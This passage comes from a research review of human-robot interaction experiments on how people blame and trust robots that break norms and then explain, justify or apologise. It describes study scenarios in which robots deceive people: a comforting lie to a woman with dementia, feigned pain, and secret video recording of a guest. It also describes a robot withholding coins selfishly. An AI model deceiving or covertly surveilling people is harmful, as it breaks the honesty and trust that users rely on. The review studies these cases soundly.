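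Blame was also a poor guide to trust in these stories. In the first 2016 experiment, participants gave higher ratings to agents that intervened, on a scale that combined trust, reliance, intelligence and how well co-workers would like them. They blamed the human more for intervening than for standing back, but still found him more trustworthy when he intervened. A robot that persuaded people to blame it less for holding back might therefore gain little trust.

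The robot did not speak in any of the dilemma experiments. Komatsu and colleagues say further studies should explore, among other questions, how a robot's explanations affect blame.

### Three deceptive robots

Rosero and colleagues used more ordinary settings and asked directly about justification. They analyzed answers from 498 people recruited online, who each read one of three stories about a robot that deceives someone.

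In the first, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, asks her home-care robot when her husband will be back. He died about three years ago, but her illness keeps her from remembering. The robot tells her that he will be home soon. In the second, a robot working in a home goods store helps a colleague, Anita, carry a large couch and says it will feel really sore tomorrow, although it cannot feel anything. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks someone else to help. In the third, a robot housekeeper in a vacation rental secretly records video while it cleans, including when the guest is in the house.

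The stories represent three kinds of deception from the literature on technology ethics: misrepresenting the outside world, pretending to have an inner state, and concealing a capacity. Participants first rated their approval of the robot's behavior from -100 to +100 and then its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. Later they answered an open question, "How would you justify what the robot did?" Three researchers coded the answers for common themes and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Between 161 and 169 people read each story. The table gives counts for the open question because some percentages in the article do not match its counts.

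| Story | Mean approval | Mean deceptiveness | Gave a common justification | Called the act unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting lie to Maria | 22.7 | 62.4 | 98 | 10 |
| Feigned soreness | -39.3 | 60.4 | 45 | 38 |
| Secret recording | -74.6 | 78.3 | 38 | 58 |

People found the lie to Maria and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive, yet their approval differed by 62 points, so the breach of honesty can't explain the difference by itself. One explanation, from the theory of superseding norms, is that people also weigh the purpose of the deception. Of the 98 people who gave a common justification for the lie, 64 said that it prevented harm and 34 that it spared Maria's feelings. Almost everyone who defended the feigned soreness (44 of 45) said that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers. Bonding with co-workers is a recognizable social norm, but apparently most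 people wouldn't put it above honesty here.

For the secret recording, 23 people appealed to safety or the robberies in the area, and 15 thought the video might be used to check the quality of the cleaning. These answers were partly guesses, because the story mentions the robberies but never says why the robot is recording. Maria's story nearly gives readers a defense. It says that the truth may bring back painful memories, that she will probably ask again if the robot ignores her, and that the robot cannot consult her doctor every time. Some of the gap between 98 and 38 may therefore reflect how much information the stories gave. If so, a justification from the robot could make the most difference in a case like the recording, where the reason is not obvious, although it would still have to persuade the 58 people who thought nothing could justify the recording.

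People within each group also disagreed widely. Approval of the lie to Maria had a standard deviation of 59.4, so many people disapproved even though the average was modestly positive. A robot that told Maria's family it had lied to protect her would satisfy some relatives and anger others, even if they all understood its reason.

Some participants did not think the robot should answer for the deception. In the rental story, 111 people said that the owner or manager had also behaved deceptively, and only 32 thought that the robot alone had. In the other two stories, most people named nobody else. When participants tried to justify the feigned soreness, 46 mentioned the robot's programming or its inability to deceive, about as many as gave a common justification. The number was 14 for the lie and 25 for the recording. A guest who discovers the camera will probably want to hear from the owner,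 and could see the housekeeping robot's explanation about burglars as another attempt to mislead.

Rosero and colleagues show which norms people recognize as defenses of a robot's deception, but they did not measure whether hearing such a defense lowers blame. Participants supplied the justifications themselves, after rating their approval, and no robot defended itself. Someone who already approved of the lie could easily find a reason for it afterwards. The question also invited participants to construct a defense, which they could do without being convinced by it.

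To test that, researchers would have to show comparable groups the same violation and vary only what the robot says afterwards. One group would hear a justification, another an explanation that names no norm, and a third nothing. Brown University lists a 2025 article by Phillips and Malle, *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust, even under moral disagreement*, but its text was not consulted for this report.

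## What independent studies find about robots' explanations and trust

Research groups outside Malle's have mostly studied trust repair, the attempt to restore trust after a violation. In a typical experiment, a robot makes a mistake and then apologizes, denies responsibility, promises to do better or explains what happened. Fewer experiments study robots that cause trouble deliberately, as a robot does when it breaks a standing norm to resolve a norm conflict. The experiments usually measure trust rather than blame, so they test only part of Malle's claim.

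### Errors and choices

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, directly compared the effects of an error and a choice. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, played a computer game in which they scouted two areas for enemy troops, following a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half, and an experimenter in the next room controlled both. During each mission, the partner led the student toward an explosive, which went off a few meters ahead but did no harm.

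The partner then explained itself. In one mission, it admitted that it had given the wrong advice and said its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route "because we had to keep moving." Both times it acknowledged exposing the student to danger. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission.

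| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all rose after it blamed its sensor, and benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. When the partner said it had chosen the risk, only ability recovered. Integrity stayed about where it was after the explosion, and benevolence fell further (p = 0.002). Students also liked the partner less after hearing about the choice, although they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

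In Malle's terms, the story about the sensor is an excuse, and some students did distinguish between the partner and its faulty equipment. The other explanation is harder to classify and is at best an incomplete justification. The experimenters had told students to search quickly as well as thoroughly, so the partner was referring to a duty they shared. But it didn't say why speed mattered more than the student's safety, or what harm a delay would have caused.

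The result fits the path model of blame. The explosion was the same in both missions, but in one the partner explained that it had knowingly taken the risk, which gave students reason to judge its priorities. However, the partner admitted a failure only in the first message, and Kox and colleagues think this may have turned that message into an apology. Every partner also gave some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether admitting the choice did more damage than silence would have. Students who heard nothing might have assumed that the sensor had failed.

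Kox and colleagues expected the explanations to work differently for humans and robots, but they found no difference. They suspect the two characters on a screen were too similar. With only 22 students per group, they could also have missed a difference as small as the one in the coal-mine studies.

The robot's choice in that game served the mission, but Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025), in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, studied a selfish robot. More than 200 people played an online game in which they and a robot teammate searched for coins separately, then each decided whether to share their coins with the team. In one version, the robot shared but had found nothing, a performance violation. In the other, it kept its coins, a moral violation. The robot committed its violation in several rounds, and each time it apologized, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered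 compensation or stayed silent.

The moral violation did more damage to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation was the most effective response. It increased trust and willingness to collaborate and reduced discomfort.

This doesn't show that compensation works better than justification, because the selfish robot's explanations were poor defenses. One was that it had found a lot of coins and wanted to keep them, a selfish reason that should only increase blame. Another was that players commonly keep high scores for themselves, which describes a habit, not a norm. A third was that the robot had hoped the participant would understand and thought the team would still get its bonus. The robot never appealed to a more important norm, and no such norm was available to justify its choice.

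Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports a related laboratory experiment. According to a master's thesis of the same title, participants played collaborative games with Pepper, a humanoid robot that either played badly or cheated. Cheating reduced moral trust more, while playing badly affected performance trust. After both kinds of violation, the robot's denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, and people who were generally trusting responded better to apologies. The robot never explained or justified its behavior, so the experiment is more useful as evidence that people distinguish moral trust from performance trust, which the high correlations within Malle and Ullman's questionnaire had left in some doubt.

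### Accounts that name a norm

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested something much closer to a justification. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate, whose help they needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot spent 30 seconds refusing to come because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come right now and had to help someone evacuate first.

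The second message names a duty and puts it ahead of the player's request. It doesn't say that a person's life matters more than a fire, but few players would need to be told that. It also tells players something they could not have worked out themselves.

Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. At first, the reason made little difference. Average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who read "I'm busy" and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who got the reason. But by the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who got the reason and only to 6.21 among the others (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal at first and judge it more calmly later. If so, an experiment that measures trust only straight after the robot speaks could miss much of the benefit of giving a reason.

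A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gave weaker support. Trust fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 points in the group given the reason. These declines are almost the same size, so the questionnaire shows little benefit from the explanation. Webb and colleagues take the results as a sign that the explanation helped, because only the first decline was statistically significant (p = 0.047, against 0.090 for the second). On individual items, ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose in the group given the reason and fell in the other.

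Besides leaving out the duty, "I'm busy" is curt and tells the player almost nothing. A polite refusal that gave an ordinary reason, such as being at the far end of the building, might have restored trust just as well as the message that mentioned the duty.

An earlier project found almost no benefit from a robot stating its principles. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) first asked 348 people why a robot or a human had acted as it did in a series of moral dilemmas. They derived five rules from the answers: do what helps yourself, what helps others, what is logical, what is good, or what is normal. They then showed 410 adults a video in which a lifelike robot called Ray stated one of these rules as its own.

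Ray then described seven situations in which it had kept one norm and broken another. For example, it had harmed someone to protect its friends, and it had cheated at trivia to catch up with a competitor who was cheating. Participants rated how good or bad each action was and how responsible Ray was for it, then answered questions about trust. The choice of rule had no significant overall effect on any of these judgments.

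Banks and Koban repeated the experiment with 76 students who met the robot in person, and again found little effect, except in a story where Ray freed a child from a bully's trap and put the bully in it. Students who had heard Ray say that it did whatever was normal rated its responsibility at 4.00 out of 7, while the averages for the other rules ranged from 5.07 to 5.71. The overall test for this story was significant (p = 0.030), but no two rules differed significantly from each other. Banks and Koban acknowledge that the result could be due to chance, which could easily happen with seven stories. The lower responsibility rating could also mean less credit rather than less blame, because some students may have approved of the rescue.

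These results count against the idea that a robot can win people over by announcing good principles. They are weaker evidence about justification, because Ray stated its rule once, before describing any of its actions, and never explained how the rule applied to them. A robot that says it does what is good has not explained why cheating was good in a particular case. The rule about being normal mostly meant conforming to what other people do, which gives no guidance when two norms conflict.

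Many participants also didn't take in the rule as Ray had stated it. When asked to pick it from a list, 66 percent of those who answered straight after the video chose correctly, compared with 51 percent of the students, who answered at the end of the session. Every participant heard a rule, so the experiments compared the five rules with one another but not with hearing no rule.

### Whether people believe the robot

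A robot's words may also fail because people doubt that a robot could mean them. Esterwood and Robert (2023) examined this in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* with 400 people who played an online warehouse game. A robot picked ten boxes, and the participant checked their serial numbers. In four of the five conditions, the robot picked the wrong box three times. After each error, depending on the condition, it apologized, claimed that it had picked the right box, promised to do better or said nothing. In the fifth, it made no errors.

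Before the game, participants rated how much they thought the robot had conscious experience (the capacity for feelings such as regret or pain) and intentional agency (the capacity to plan and act for reasons). Apologies and denials worked better among people who attributed more conscious experience to the robot, but promises did not. Perceived intentional agency made no significant difference to how well any of the three responses worked.

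Perceived experience predicted trust more strongly when the robot apologized than when it stayed silent (p = 0.025), but not significantly more strongly when it denied fault than when it stayed silent (p = 0.147). Esterwood and Robert suggest that people who think a robot can have feelings find it more sincere.

The robot had only made errors, so none of its messages was a justification. A justification expresses no regret but implies that the robot weighed one norm against another, so its effect might depend more on whether people believe the robot can act intentionally than on whether they believe it has conscious experience. A justification could also work against the robot because, as Esterwood and Robert point out, people may hold a robot more responsible for a violation if they see it as acting intentionally.

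Repeated violations make trust harder to repair. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports on another study by Esterwood and Robert, in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations. In the warehouse experiment, however, apologies and denials kept working over three errors for people who saw the robot as highly capable of experience. A care robot that often has to choose between norms could still exhaust people's patience, even if each justification were sound.

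A robot's statements about itself also have to be believable. When an offer seems too generous, people imagine hidden motives and risks, called "phantom costs." In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed 292 Americans a picture of either a person or a small humanoid robot offering them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. The person or robot explained that it had been eating with friends and had cookies left over.

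On a seven-point scale, participants rated the plausibility of this story at 5.45 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted whoever made the offer, and the less likely they were to accept the cookie. Implausibility affected moral trust and performance trust about equally, although Lebrun and colleagues had expected a larger effect on moral trust.

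The robot's story explained an odd offer and was not a justification. Lebrun and colleagues also measured plausibility without varying it, so the same correlation could have arisen because people who already trusted the robot were more willing to believe its story. However, once the analysis took plausibility into account, participants suspected the robot of fewer bad intentions than the person.

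If implausible reasons do reduce trust, a robot can't always use the defenses that people use. The care-home robot that told Tom's daughter about his heart medicine would lose trust if it said it had lain awake worrying about him. "You could die without the medicine" avoids this problem because it depends on facts about Tom, not on the robot's inner life. Justifications may therefore suit robots better than appeals to emotion, but none of these experiments compared the two.

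### Which differences the studies tested

The experiments' results conflict partly because the experiments compared different things. The table sorts them by the type of violation and the type and plausibility of the account, and separates what each one tested from what a reader might infer.

| Difference | Who tested it | What is only an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Violation: error or choice | Kox and colleagues, with the same explosion and two explanations | That admitting a choice is worse than saying nothing |
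| Violation: poor performance or selfishness | Nagy and colleagues | That breaking a norm for a good cause does less damage than breaking it selfishly |
| Account: a competing duty or a curt refusal | Webb and colleagues | That the duty restored trust, and not the politeness or extra detail |
| Account: one general principle or another | Banks and Koban | That a principle would also fail if the robot applied it to a particular act |
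| Account: apology, denial, promise or silence | Esterwood and Robert, after errors only | That beliefs about a robot's mind affect justifications in the same way |
| Plausibility of the reason | Nobody varied it; Lebrun and colleagues measured it | That making a reason more plausible would increase trust |

The contrast between the scouting game and the firefighting game is the most interesting one for Malle's claim. In the scouting game, the robot put speed ahead of the participant's safety, and its explanation lowered its rating for benevolence. In the firefighting game, the robot put a stranger's safety ahead of the participant's request, and trust in it recovered almost completely. Malle's theory predicts this pattern, because saving a life is a stronger superseding norm than saving time.

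But the games differed in other ways too. An explosion is more alarming than a 30-second wait, and the firefighting robot gave its reason during the violation, while the scouting partner did so afterwards. The firefighting robot also came to help as soon as it was free, so players could judge it by its later conduct as well as its words. A direct test would keep the explosion and change only the reason for the hurry, telling some participants that the mission was running late and others that a wounded soldier was waiting.
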